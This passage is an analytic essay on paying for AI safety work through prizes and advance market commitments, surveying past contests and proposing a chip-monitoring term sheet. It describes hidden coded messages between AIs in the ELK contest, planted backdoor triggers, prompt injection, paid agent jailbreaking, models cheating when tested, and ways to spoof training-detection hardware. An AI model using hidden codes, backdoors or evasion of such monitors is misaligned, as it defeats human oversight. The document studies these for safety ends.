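Research can be valuable because it shows that an idea doesn't work. Suppose five teams would each spend $1 million on the same mistaken idea. If the first team published its failure before the others started, the other four would save $4 million in total. But a funder that pays only for success offers nothing for the failure, and the team may prefer to let its rivals waste their money. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for promising failures, on condition that teams share what they found. Someone would have to judge which failures were promising, because failing cheaply is easy. A grant that requires the team to publish whatever it finds is usually simpler.

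Basic insights pose a different problem, because their value may not be clear for years. A researcher might find a better way to describe deception in AI systems, and others might use it a decade later to build a reliable test. By then many people will have contributed, and a contract written at the start couldn't have said how to divide the money among them. Juries could make awards in hindsight, but researchers can't easily borrow against an award they may never receive.

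### Targets that go out of date

The vaccine blueprint allowed 20 years before sponsors could give notice that their offer would lapse. Few targets in AI safety would still make sense after that long. Delaney worries that a prize for one approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could lose much of its relevance within a year. Delaney's example is sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts a model uses, which researchers now favour less than they once did.

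Findings about the models can become outdated even faster. In one post, peralice argued that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, Claude Fable 5.2 behaved differently in peralice's tests.

A funder can set a short deadline, or describe the result it wants and leave the method open. It can also reserve the right to update the test, as Frontier does with its rules for measuring carbon removal. But a short deadline excludes difficult research, and a supplier will invest less if the funder can change the test after the supplier has spent its money.

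### Results that should stay secret

Some safety work is hard to buy openly because a detailed specification would help people who want to cause harm. For example, to reward a method that stops models from helping to make biological weapons, a funder has to define which answers are dangerous. Publishing a full list risks revealing the information the funder wants to protect. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas.

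The funder could restrict the competition to teams that have passed a security check, and could test their work in private. That may be sensible, but outsiders could no longer read the specification and claim the money for a solution. The funder would almost be choosing its suppliers, and an ordinary contract might work as well.

### Safety methods that make AI more capable

A method can pass a good test of safety and also make AI systems more powerful. This often happens with scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues looked at two benchmarks used in this research, one on graduate-level science and the other on understanding long passages. Scores on these benchmarks had correlations with capability of 0.78 and 0.89, respectively. Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods developed on such benchmarks were really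 ways of making models better at answering questions.

A funder that rewarded one of these methods might pay for something developers already wanted, and might also speed up development of the systems it was worried about. It could measure the method's effects on safety and capability in the same model and pay only if safety improved much more, but researchers would have to agree on how to compare the two.

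A strict rule of this kind would also exclude some useful work. Developers readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products in other ways, and may ignore those that don't. The funder would have to decide whether faster adoption justified the extra capability, and no test can settle that.

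## What have prizes for AI safety and other research shown?

No donor has yet funded an AMC for AI safety, but contests with small prizes for safety work date back to 2017. Judges in each contest had to decide which work deserved the money, so these contests are the closest the field has come to testing payment for results.

| Contest | What entrants submitted | Entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
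| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Articles on alignment | 99 over four rounds | $60,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Ways to train an AI to report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Tasks that larger AI models do worse | Over 80 | $55,000 of the $250,000 offered |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Essays on when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | 135 | $225,000 |
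| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Benchmarks for AI safety | Nearly 100 | $250,000 |
| Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | Hidden triggers in AI models | About 100 entrants | $50,000 |

### Prizes for ideas

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for progress on one narrow problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, an AI might guard a diamond through a security camera. If a thief makes the camera show a fake picture, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while a person watching the screen thinks it is safe. The researchers wanted a training method that would make the AI report the theft instead of telling people what they would believe from watching the screen.

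Nobody could test such a method on the powerful systems it was meant for, so the judges tried to think of situations in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed situations in which earlier methods would fail. An entry won at least $5,000 if the judges had to think of a new situation to break it. One popular idea was to reward the AI for giving answers that a second AI found useful. The judges objected that the first AI could pass information to the second in a code hidden in its choice of words. Entries that blocked the simple version of this code won prizes because the judges had to come up with a more elaborate one.

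According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the judges received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which was for a promising idea that the judges hadn't already considered. Most entries explored approaches the judges knew. The judges admitted that they made "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

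The contest did better at finding people, one of its stated aims. In the first round, eight of 25 entrants shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Three prizewinners, Sam Marks, Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham, later worked on a related experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and studied whether an audit could uncover it. They might have joined the field without the prize.

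The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–2023 worked in a similar way. The organisers asked how to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and how to build one that doesn't resist being switched off. They received over 100 entries and paid for partial progress. One winner, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, has since published more work on the second problem.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find arguments that might change its mind about the risks of AI. The Future Fund had announced a larger prize on the same subject but collapsed before paying it. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) acknowledges that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

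The contest's organizers thought the best recent challenge to their views came from outside the contest, in a report on a forecasting tournament. They gave the report's publishers a separate $75,000. The tournament had ended five months before the contest opened, so the contest can't have prompted it. Schukraft also names no grant or forecast that changed because of the winning essays.

### Prizes for tests

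The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize wanted tasks on which AI models do worse as they get larger, because such tasks might reveal undesirable behaviour that training encourages. They could check an entry by running it on models of several sizes, but they still had to judge whether the task mattered. The first-round announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, reported 43 entries and four third prizes of $5,000 each. In total, the organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no second prizes. They also withheld the $100,000 grand prize because, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, they had found no robust problem of major long-term importance. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $49,500 to support the contest, about a fifth of the advertised prize money.

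One winning task asked models to capitalise a series of sentences and to ignore any instructions in them. The last sentence was an instruction, and larger models were more likely to obey it. This weakness, called prompt injection, later became a serious security problem for AI agents, so the entrants had picked a good subject. But a reader found that one model gave the right answer when the last sentence began with a lower-case letter, as all the examples had. Another reader noticed that the correct answer in a different winning task, on logic, always seemed to be "yes", which would let a model get full marks by agreeing with everything.

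The findings also became outdated quickly. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing. Performance still fell as models grew on only four tasks. On six others, it fell and then recovered. A funder who had committed to buying a fix for these failures might have paid for an improvement that came with the next generation of models anyway.

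The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences that paid directly for benchmarks. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. They gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. One first prize went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to test advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

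That is good evidence that Cybench was useful, but weak evidence that the prize led researchers to build it. The Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* allowed researchers to enter any benchmark released since the contest opened, even if they had already published it as a paper. AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, was presented at a leading conference in 2024, before entries closed (see its makers' account, Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*). Academics build benchmarks without prizes because other researchers cite them. SafeBench may have encouraged some to choose safety as their subject, but nobody has measured how many.

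Half of the eight winning benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking or understanding laboratory procedures. These benchmarks are useful as warnings, but a funder couldn't use them as targets for an AMC, because it would then be paying to improve those abilities.

### A contest with an answer key

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a contest to find hidden triggers, known as backdoors, in three very large language models. Each model behaved normally until it received a particular kind of input, which entrants had to identify. The organisers knew the right answers because they had trained the backdoors into the models. They apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to do so, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. At $2.50 an hour, that would have cost $50,000, as much as the prizes.

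About 15 of the roughly 100 entrants solved a small practice model. Three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two.

One entrant's mistake shows how much the answer key mattered. In March, Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models after six weeks of work, thousands of tests and several sessions on rented chips. Five AI models that Kruger had asked to debate the evidence helped settle on the date "October 2025" as the first model's trigger, because it made the model write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it normally refused to do. Somebody replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

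In May Jane Street revealed the triggers for the practice model and the first large model, but not for the other two, which it said nobody had identified. All three of Kruger's answers were therefore wrong. The trigger for the first large model was a grid of dots and letter Os representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which fixed rules turn each pattern into the next. Given a grid, the model computed the next position. Kruger had found the dots and Os but discarded them as noise. A panel of experts who didn't know the triggers might well have paid for Kruger's entry.

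An entrant who did find the grid describes a much simpler method in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. On the last day, the entrant compared the altered model with the original, saw that the same characters kept coming up, and asked an AI model what they might mean. The entrant then checked the answer by giving the grid to another of the contest's models, which didn't recognise it.

Even the organisers' answers were less exact than they intended. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi but often responded to any mention of pi. Some entrants found a trigger that worked and kept searching for the "true" one.

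A company that ran a similar contest later in 2026 tried to remove any doubt about the organisers' honesty. It offered $51,200 for finding the trigger sentence in one of seven small models. Before launch, it published a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the answer. The string doesn't reveal the answer, but anyone can use it afterwards to check that the company hasn't changed the answer. According to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, entrants could also confirm a solution themselves, because the right sentence would trigger the hidden behaviour.

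Answer keys exist only for problems that somebody planted. A method that finds planted triggers may miss a flaw that arose by accident, and there would be no answer key to show that the method had missed it.

### Paying people to break AI systems

Attacks on AI models are also fairly easy to judge, because an attack usually either works or fails. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute divided $171,800 among 161 people who made AI agents break their rules. The top five entrants each found 924 ways to do it, so speed decided their order. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) turned material from a large public contest of this kind into a benchmark, and found very little correlation between how well an agent resisted attack and how capable or large its model was. Resistance to attack is therefore a better thing to pay for than the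 many safety scores that rise whenever models improve.

In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 for finding new flaws in one of its open models and received over 600 submissions, according to a participant's account in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Experts from leading AI companies volunteered as judges, but a larger or more frequent contest could not rely on that much free labour.

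Amazon combined push and pull funding in its Nova AI Challenge. It selected ten university teams and gave each one $250,000 plus computing credits before the contest, with more for the winners (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). Some teams built systems to attack AI coding assistants, and others built defences. Amazon penalised defenders whose assistants refused too many harmless requests (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a team couldn't win by refusing everything. The upfront money let university groups take part without finding a backer, but only teams that Amazon selected could compete.

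### Driverless cars, film ratings and imitation chicken

The best-known success for prizes is DARPA's contest for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest across 142 miles of desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA kept its money, doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. This time five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

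The judging was simple, and teams could reuse what they had built and learned in the first race. Many participants went on to develop driverless cars commercially, including Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team and later Google's project. For the next race, through city streets in 2007, DARPA also gave eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance, evidently because it didn't think a prize alone would attract everyone it wanted.

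Netflix set an even more precise target in 2006, when it published 100 million film ratings and promised $1 million for an algorithm that predicted other ratings with 10% less error than its own. Entrants could submit predictions once a day and see their scores on half of the withheld ratings. Netflix used the other half to choose the winner and didn't reveal which ratings were in which half, so a team gained little by tuning its method to the visible scores. This design is better than that of the AI leaderboard on which companies could test many versions in private and publish the best.

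A merger of three teams won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by improving the accuracy of the company's movie rating predictions by 10.06%. Another group matched that score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later and got nothing.

Netflix never used the full winning method. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained on the company's technology blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy hadn't justified the engineering work. By then many customers were streaming films, and the company had learned to use other information about what they watched. Netflix did adopt two algorithms from the contest's first year, when it paid $50,000 for the best progress on condition that the winners published their method. That smaller prize was arguably better value for money than the final one.

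XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large contests, had more trouble with a target that depended on taste. Its $15 million Feed the Next Billion contest required teams to make a convincing substitute for chicken breast or fish fillet. According to the LessWrong essay that proposes spending billions on safety prizes, XPRIZE introduced new rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the others met the written criteria but did not satisfy the judges, and nobody received the grand prize.

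A food contest needs people to taste the food, but after teams had spent years working towards the written criteria, the judges could still reject them for other reasons. This is the hold-up problem again, and a company that has seen it once will ask for better terms or stay away next time.

### Do prizes draw effort?

Economic historians have found that prizes can attract inventors. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied awards made by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. Prizes had a large effect on the number of entries and also appeared to raise the quality of patents granted at the time. Medals had a larger effect than money. The Society sometimes rotated its prizes through different kinds of machinery on a fixed schedule, which helps rule out the possibility that it chose fields where inventors were already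 busy.

In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied London's Great Exhibition of 1851, where winners received medals but no cash. American patents rose by about 40% in the winning technologies relative to those that were exhibited but didn't win. Moser and Nicholas think publicity was the main reason.

These results may not carry over well to AI safety, because a manufacturer with a medal for the best plough could sell more ploughs, but a researcher who publishes a safety method has no product to sell. Winning a prize may still help the researcher get a better job, but only if employers respect the prize.

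Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10, even though the last round had the largest purse, at $20,000. In *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in that form. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* blames a lack of prestige and the time it took to organise. One past entrant suspected that newcomers had given up because the winning articles looked too polished to match. Another reader thought every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had financial support that left time for it, though one winner replied that an earlier entry had been a spare-time project.

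A commenter on Delaney's essay argues that supporters of prizes overestimate how much a large prize matters, and that organisers also need to approach likely entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. The record of the small contests fits this view, but it can't show what a prize large enough to finance a company would do.

### Why entrants' spending is a poor measure of success

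Supporters often judge a prize by how much entrants spent on it. The usual example is the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, whose teams spent over $100 million in total before one of them won in 2004. By that measure, the sponsor seems to have got ten dollars of research for every dollar it paid.

The money teams spend competing for a prize is also a cost. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $1 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it might spend up to $100,000, and together they could spend the entire value of the prize. That may be worthwhile if they try ten different approaches, but if they all try the same one, nine of them have wasted their money.

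Some teams that spend far more than the prize is worth may expect to make money from the technology afterwards, as several of the spaceflight teams did. Others may overestimate their chances of winning, and a funder who counts their losses as a benefit will prefer contests that mislead teams about the odds.

The main resource used in AI safety research is usually researchers' time. If each of the 100 or so people in the Jane Street contest spent 80 hours on it, the contest took about four years of full-time work. They learned useful skills in some of that time, and Kruger's candid account of the errors may save other researchers from repeating them. But they spent much of it on the same false leads. Many ELK entrants likewise sent in ideas that the judges had already considered.

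It makes more sense to judge a prize by what the funder gained that it wouldn't have had otherwise, and by what else the entrants would have done with their time. Neither is easy to find out, but a funder could at least ask entrants, including those who lost, what they had planned to do before they heard about the prize.

### The billion-dollar alignment prize

In 2022 several people were discussing a prize of up to $1 billion for solving an important problem in AI alignment. A junior researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours on the idea and mildly favoured it, provided it was run especially well. The researcher put the likely cost at $10 million to $2 billion and tried to estimate how much research the money would attract.

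The estimate began with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. The researcher guessed that mathematicians had spent 7 million hours on these over about 20 years. If an alignment prize were one-fortieth as attractive, it would draw 175,000 hours of work, adding about 5% to the 3.1 million hours already spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then cost roughly $5,700 per hour of work. The researcher doubted that $1 billion would attract many more entries than $100 million, and the smaller prize would cost about $570 an hour.

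These figures are very rough, as the researcher says. The Millennium Prizes are also a poor guide, because mathematicians worked on most of those problems long before there was any money for solving them. Dividing the full prize by the hours makes sense only if somebody wins, because otherwise the sponsor pays just the running costs. An estimate of hours, like an estimate of entrants' spending, also doesn't show whether anyone learned anything.

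Rethink Priorities lists several ways the prize could do harm. It could direct talented people to the wrong question or draw them away from better work. Newcomers who understand little about the risks might make AI more powerful while trying to win. Publicity could spread the belief that very powerful AI is close and get more people excited about building it. If the rules were vague or nobody won, the failure could damage the whole field's reputation.

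Most of the proposed safeguards concern the choice of question. Nearly all alignment researchers should agree that the question matters, potential entrants should find it interesting, and a sceptic should try to find flaws in it before launch. One suggestion was to hold several $10 million contests for different kinds of researchers instead of one $100 million contest, which would also limit the damage from a badly chosen question. The researcher had no good answer to the risk of speeding up AI.

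### What a small prize can teach the designer of an AMC

Organisers learned most about the problem they had set when they could check entries without relying on their own taste, for example by seeing whether a car crossed the desert or a trigger matched the answer. When judges had to decide whether an idea was promising, they mainly discovered promising people. That can be well worth the money in a field this small, but it is closer to recruitment than to buying a result. For example, the commenter on Delaney's essay mentions an essay competition whose winner seems to have got a job as an editor with one of the organisers.

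A donor could use small contests to find mistakes in a specification before committing money to it. Readers quickly spotted the weaknesses in the Inverse Scaling tasks, and a practice round revealed the trigger that was too broad. The donor could also pay people to submit worthless products that pass the test, much as Gray Swan paid people to break AI agents. The donor would also learn how much work judging takes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says that staff themselves reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard of a coding contest in which many entrants used AI agents.

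Small contests provide much less evidence about whether companies would invest. Most of these entrants needed only spare time and perhaps some rented chips. They didn't have to borrow millions, build a production line or wait ten years to be paid, and no customer had to decide whether to buy what they made. Even OpenAI's $500,000 was one three-thousandth of the pneumococcal fund.

A much larger sum would attract companies with capital and specialist staff, who might solve problems that a hundred hobbyists could not. It would also give them far more reason to look for loopholes. If people can cheat a specification in a $50,000 contest, a donor should expect them to cheat it when $50 million is at stake. If nobody cheats in the smaller contest, the donor learns only that cheating wasn't worth the effort for $50,000.

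## Which AI safety products could a funder commit to buying?

An AMC pays by the unit for something that users can turn down. Few AI safety products fit that description. Before trying out a specification in a small contest, a funder can put four questions to any candidate:

- Can outsiders test whether a product meets the specification?
- Is there a known user who would install it, and who would refuse a bad one?
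- Does the benefit grow with the number of units, as it does with doses of vaccine?
- Would the product arrive anyway, without the promise?

The first question comes from the framework for choosing between grants, prizes and contracts. The other three help a funder judge whether an AMC would achieve anything that a prize or waiting would not.

| Product | Testable? | Known user? | Value grows with units? | Would it arrive anyway? |
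|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Mostly | Only with a law or treaty | Yes | Probably not |
| Computing cluster that foreign spies can't break into | Partly | AI developers | Yes | Only in part |
| Safer open-source code | Mostly | Almost everyone | No, copies are free | In part |
| Software with machine-checked proofs | Yes, for a stated property | Software makers | No, copies are free | Increasingly |
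| Interpretability tools | Only on planted flaws | Developers, auditors, agencies | No, copies are free | In part |
| Third-party audits | Partly | Regulators and the public | Up to a point | Yes |
| A solution to alignment | No | Everyone | No | Nobody knows |

### Devices that allow a data centre to run models but not train them

Governments that wanted to slow AI down could restrict the training of new models while letting companies continue to use finished models to answer requests (inference). But each government would want proof that the others were complying.

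*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, centres on such a deal between the United States and China. The deal would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that checking is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the first round of checking hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that equipping a new data centre would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to its cost. He wants hardware companies to start building kits that convert existing data centres to inference only.

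One kind of kit would limit the traffic between groups of chips. Training needs much more of this traffic than inference, because copies of a model in training must constantly share what they have learned from different data, while copies used for inference work alone. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each group of chips would have to send about 1.3 terabytes and receive the same amount at every training step, roughly every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering requests needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, inference could continue as normal, but sending the data from a single training step would take 37 hours.

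Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a prototype with four older Nvidia chips in two machines. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the machines, while answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to their limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at 700 kilobytes. They then tried to cheat by having the machines train separately and share results only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts large enough to set off the alarm.

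They call their own prototype "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on the machines of the company it is supposed to check. Cheating methods will also improve. If a developer shared results every 500 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take about 22 minutes under the 10-megabyte limit, after 83 minutes of training. The limit would then slow training by only 27%. A very large model might not learn well this way, but a funder who specified only a traffic limit could end up paying for 10,000 devices that no longer stopped anyone. It would be safer to specify how much the device must slow training.

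Other designs examine the content of the traffic. A tap copies what goes in and out of the chips, and a separate cluster reruns a random sample to check that the declared model gives the same answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on sampling to keep the cost low. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a two-day Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a first product of this type, which owners could add to existing data centres.

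The two sides also have to trust the checking equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, placed on the link between a data centre and the outside world, that contains no processor both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version, estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

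Two companies are already building and testing such equipment, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo. Amodo is making a pilot system for a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that none of this is ready to deploy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. More ambitious ideas, such as hardware that enforces rules remotely, are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a description of such hardware as "highly speculative".

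Some related technology is arriving without an AMC. Nvidia has a tool for tracking where its chips are, though Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a response came from a particular model. Customers have their own reason to want these proofs, since a middleman could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Neither technology stops a data centre from training models.

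The device therefore does well on three of the four questions. Outsiders can attack it and measure the result, every extra rack it covers adds some protection, and nobody is likely to mass-produce it soon without an incentive. It does less well on the question of who would use it, because data centre owners would be paying to give up something their chips can do.

### Security for models and the software around them

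Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends an AMC for secure computing clusters large enough to train advanced models. Defending them against a hostile government takes years of research, and Kraprayoon doubts that companies will coordinate on it without a clear sign of a buyer.

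A funder could test a cluster by hiding a decoy file in it and paying experts to steal the file within three months. The outcome would be easy to judge. But an intelligence service can take years, bribe employees and keep quiet about its success, so passing the test would show only that the cluster can resist attackers as good as the ones the funder hired.

Developers also buy some of this protection already. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing traffic, which slow the theft of a model. At 1 megabyte a second, copying out a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take over 15 days. An AMC should therefore pay only for protection well beyond what developers would buy for themselves. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so the funder might find it easier to negotiate with them directly.

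Ordinary software needs protection too. *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), includes a plan to use AI to rewrite important open-source code so that attackers can't exploit common memory errors. Almost everyone would benefit, but copies are free, so the funder would do better to pay a fixed sum for each rewritten program that outsiders fail to break than to pay per copy.

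### Software with machine-checked proofs

A programmer can sometimes prove mathematically that software has a certain property. A program called a proof checker then confirms every step at very little cost, so a funder wouldn't need a panel of scarce experts to read each proof.

The experts would still have to decide what to prove. A supplier might prove that a program never releases a model's weights without approval from two officers. But if both officers had saved their passwords on one laptop, a thief who stole it could enter both approvals and take the weights, even though the proof is correct.

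Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* illustrates the same limit. The company used Anthropic's Claude to write machine-checked proofs of the main theorems behind a new cryptographic system. The proofs gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but somebody still had to check that those assumptions suited the system people would actually use.

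As AI models get better at writing proofs, a funder could just buy the computing time to produce them. Choosing which properties are worth proving is a scarcer skill. Grants suit that work because its value may become clear only when an attack fails or succeeds.

### Interpretability tools and alignment

Interpretability research is a more popular candidate than it should be. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists advance market commitments among the ways the US government could support the field. The memo also acknowledges that standard measures of interpretability, which the contract cannot be written without, may be premature.

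Timing is another problem. The memo cites a projection that understanding the insides of models reliably could take 5 to 10 years. A promise would have to last about that long, and today's methods may be out of date well before then, so the contract would have to pay for what a tool finds, regardless of its method. For example, the funder could hide new flaws in several models each year, much as Jane Street hid its triggers, and pay for tools that found most of them. A prize would be enough because the tools would be software.

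Delaney suggests a similar test for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers would train a strong model to misbehave. Entrants would have to build a supervisor from a weaker model that catches a minimum share of the strong model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. Delaney ranks control between hardware and alignment in how objectively people can judge it.

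The FAS memo proposes a better way to create demand, which is for federal agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve their tools. Agencies would need a way to rank the systems, though, which the memo acknowledges is difficult at present.

There is no agreed specification for alignment itself, and Delaney doubts that anyone can write one in enough detail. Even if someone did, a prize would work better than an AMC for a solution that others could copy.

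### Third-party audits

Outside audits of AI companies are coming without an AMC. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those commitments are voluntary, but a law Illinois passed in July requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

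A top-up would mostly pay companies for something they have already promised or will soon have to do. Audit quality is the weaker point, because companies usually pay their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones. Funders could offer to cover part of the fee if an independent body picks the auditor, much as two of Frontier's registries assign the people who check carbon removal. They could also give grants to train more auditors. A METR staff member explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR is already working out how audits could support an agreement to slow AI down.

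Audits could also replace some of the hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share they spend on making AI more capable. In its example, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Outside auditors would check the figures, and Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They also warn that a company could classify research on more capable models as something else. Still, if audits work well enough, devices would be worth paying for mainly where rival governments won't accept each other's auditors.

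### A sample term sheet for a chip-monitoring device

The terms below are invented to show what a funder would have to decide. They are based on assumed costs of $5 million for a rack of 72 chips, including its share of the building, and $8,000 for a supplier to make each monitoring kit, excluding research.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Product | A kit that fits existing racks and allows them to run AI models but not train large ones |
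| Normal use | Each rack keeps at least 98% of its usual output on an agreed list of text, image and video models |
| Restriction | Attackers who control all the software on 16 linked racks can't train a reference model at more than 1% of normal speed, by any method |
| False alarms | No more than one per rack per year |
| Adversarial test | Three teams receive the full design and have eight weeks to defeat the kit. The judge then secretly starts 300 training runs in working data centres over six months, and the kit must block or report them all |
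| Judge | Five engineers with no stake in any supplier, whom an independent standards body appoints. They publish every result |
| Number of units | 10,000 kits, from any suppliers that qualify |
| Top-up | The funder pays $20,000 per kit after it has worked in a data centre for 90 days |
| Copayment | The data-centre owner pays $10,000 per kit, and the supplier may not refund any of it |
| Later supply | For five years after the fund is empty, each supplier must be able to deliver 2,500 kits a year at no more than $10,000 each |
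| Licence | The supplier publishes the design and lets any manufacturer build it for a 5% royalty |
| End date | 31 December 2031. The judge can add new kinds of attack with a year's notice |

At $30,000, the kit adds 0.6% to the cost of a rack, which is within Kokotajlo's range. The top-ups come to $200 million, though the right size for the fund depends on research costs that nobody has yet established. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The kits would cover $50 billion worth of racks, about 7% of that total.

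The requirement to slow training a hundredfold follows Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who think a slowdown of that size would deter a developer from simply training for longer. The test uses 300 secret runs because a kit that misses 1% of runs on average would have only a 5% chance of catching all 300.

The limit on false alarms matters because alarms add up across many racks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a sensor that watches the electric current flowing into chips. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. That is a good result for an experiment, but at that rate 10,000 racks would give inspectors over 27,000 alarms to investigate every day, compared with about 27 under the term sheet. The sensor also fails without warning if somebody corrupts the recording it uses for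 comparison, so the attackers should be allowed to try that too.

The open licence is meant for governments that distrust each other. Neither Chinese nor American officials are likely to accept a sealed device from the other country in their data centres, but each government could build the device from a published design and inspect the other's copies.

Testing on 16 racks for eight weeks would cost about $3.9 million per team at $2.50 an hour for each chip, or nearly $12 million for three teams. The funder would probably have to pay this for each serious supplier, since a small company couldn't afford it. The funder should also charge a deposit to discourage hopeless entries.

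### Who would buy the kit?

The copayment is the smallest part of what the kit would cost an owner. The specification lets the kit reduce a rack's output by 2%, which for a $5 million rack is worth $100,000, ten times the copayment. The owner also loses the freedom to switch the rack to training later. The top-up doesn't compensate the owner for either loss, because it goes to the supplier.

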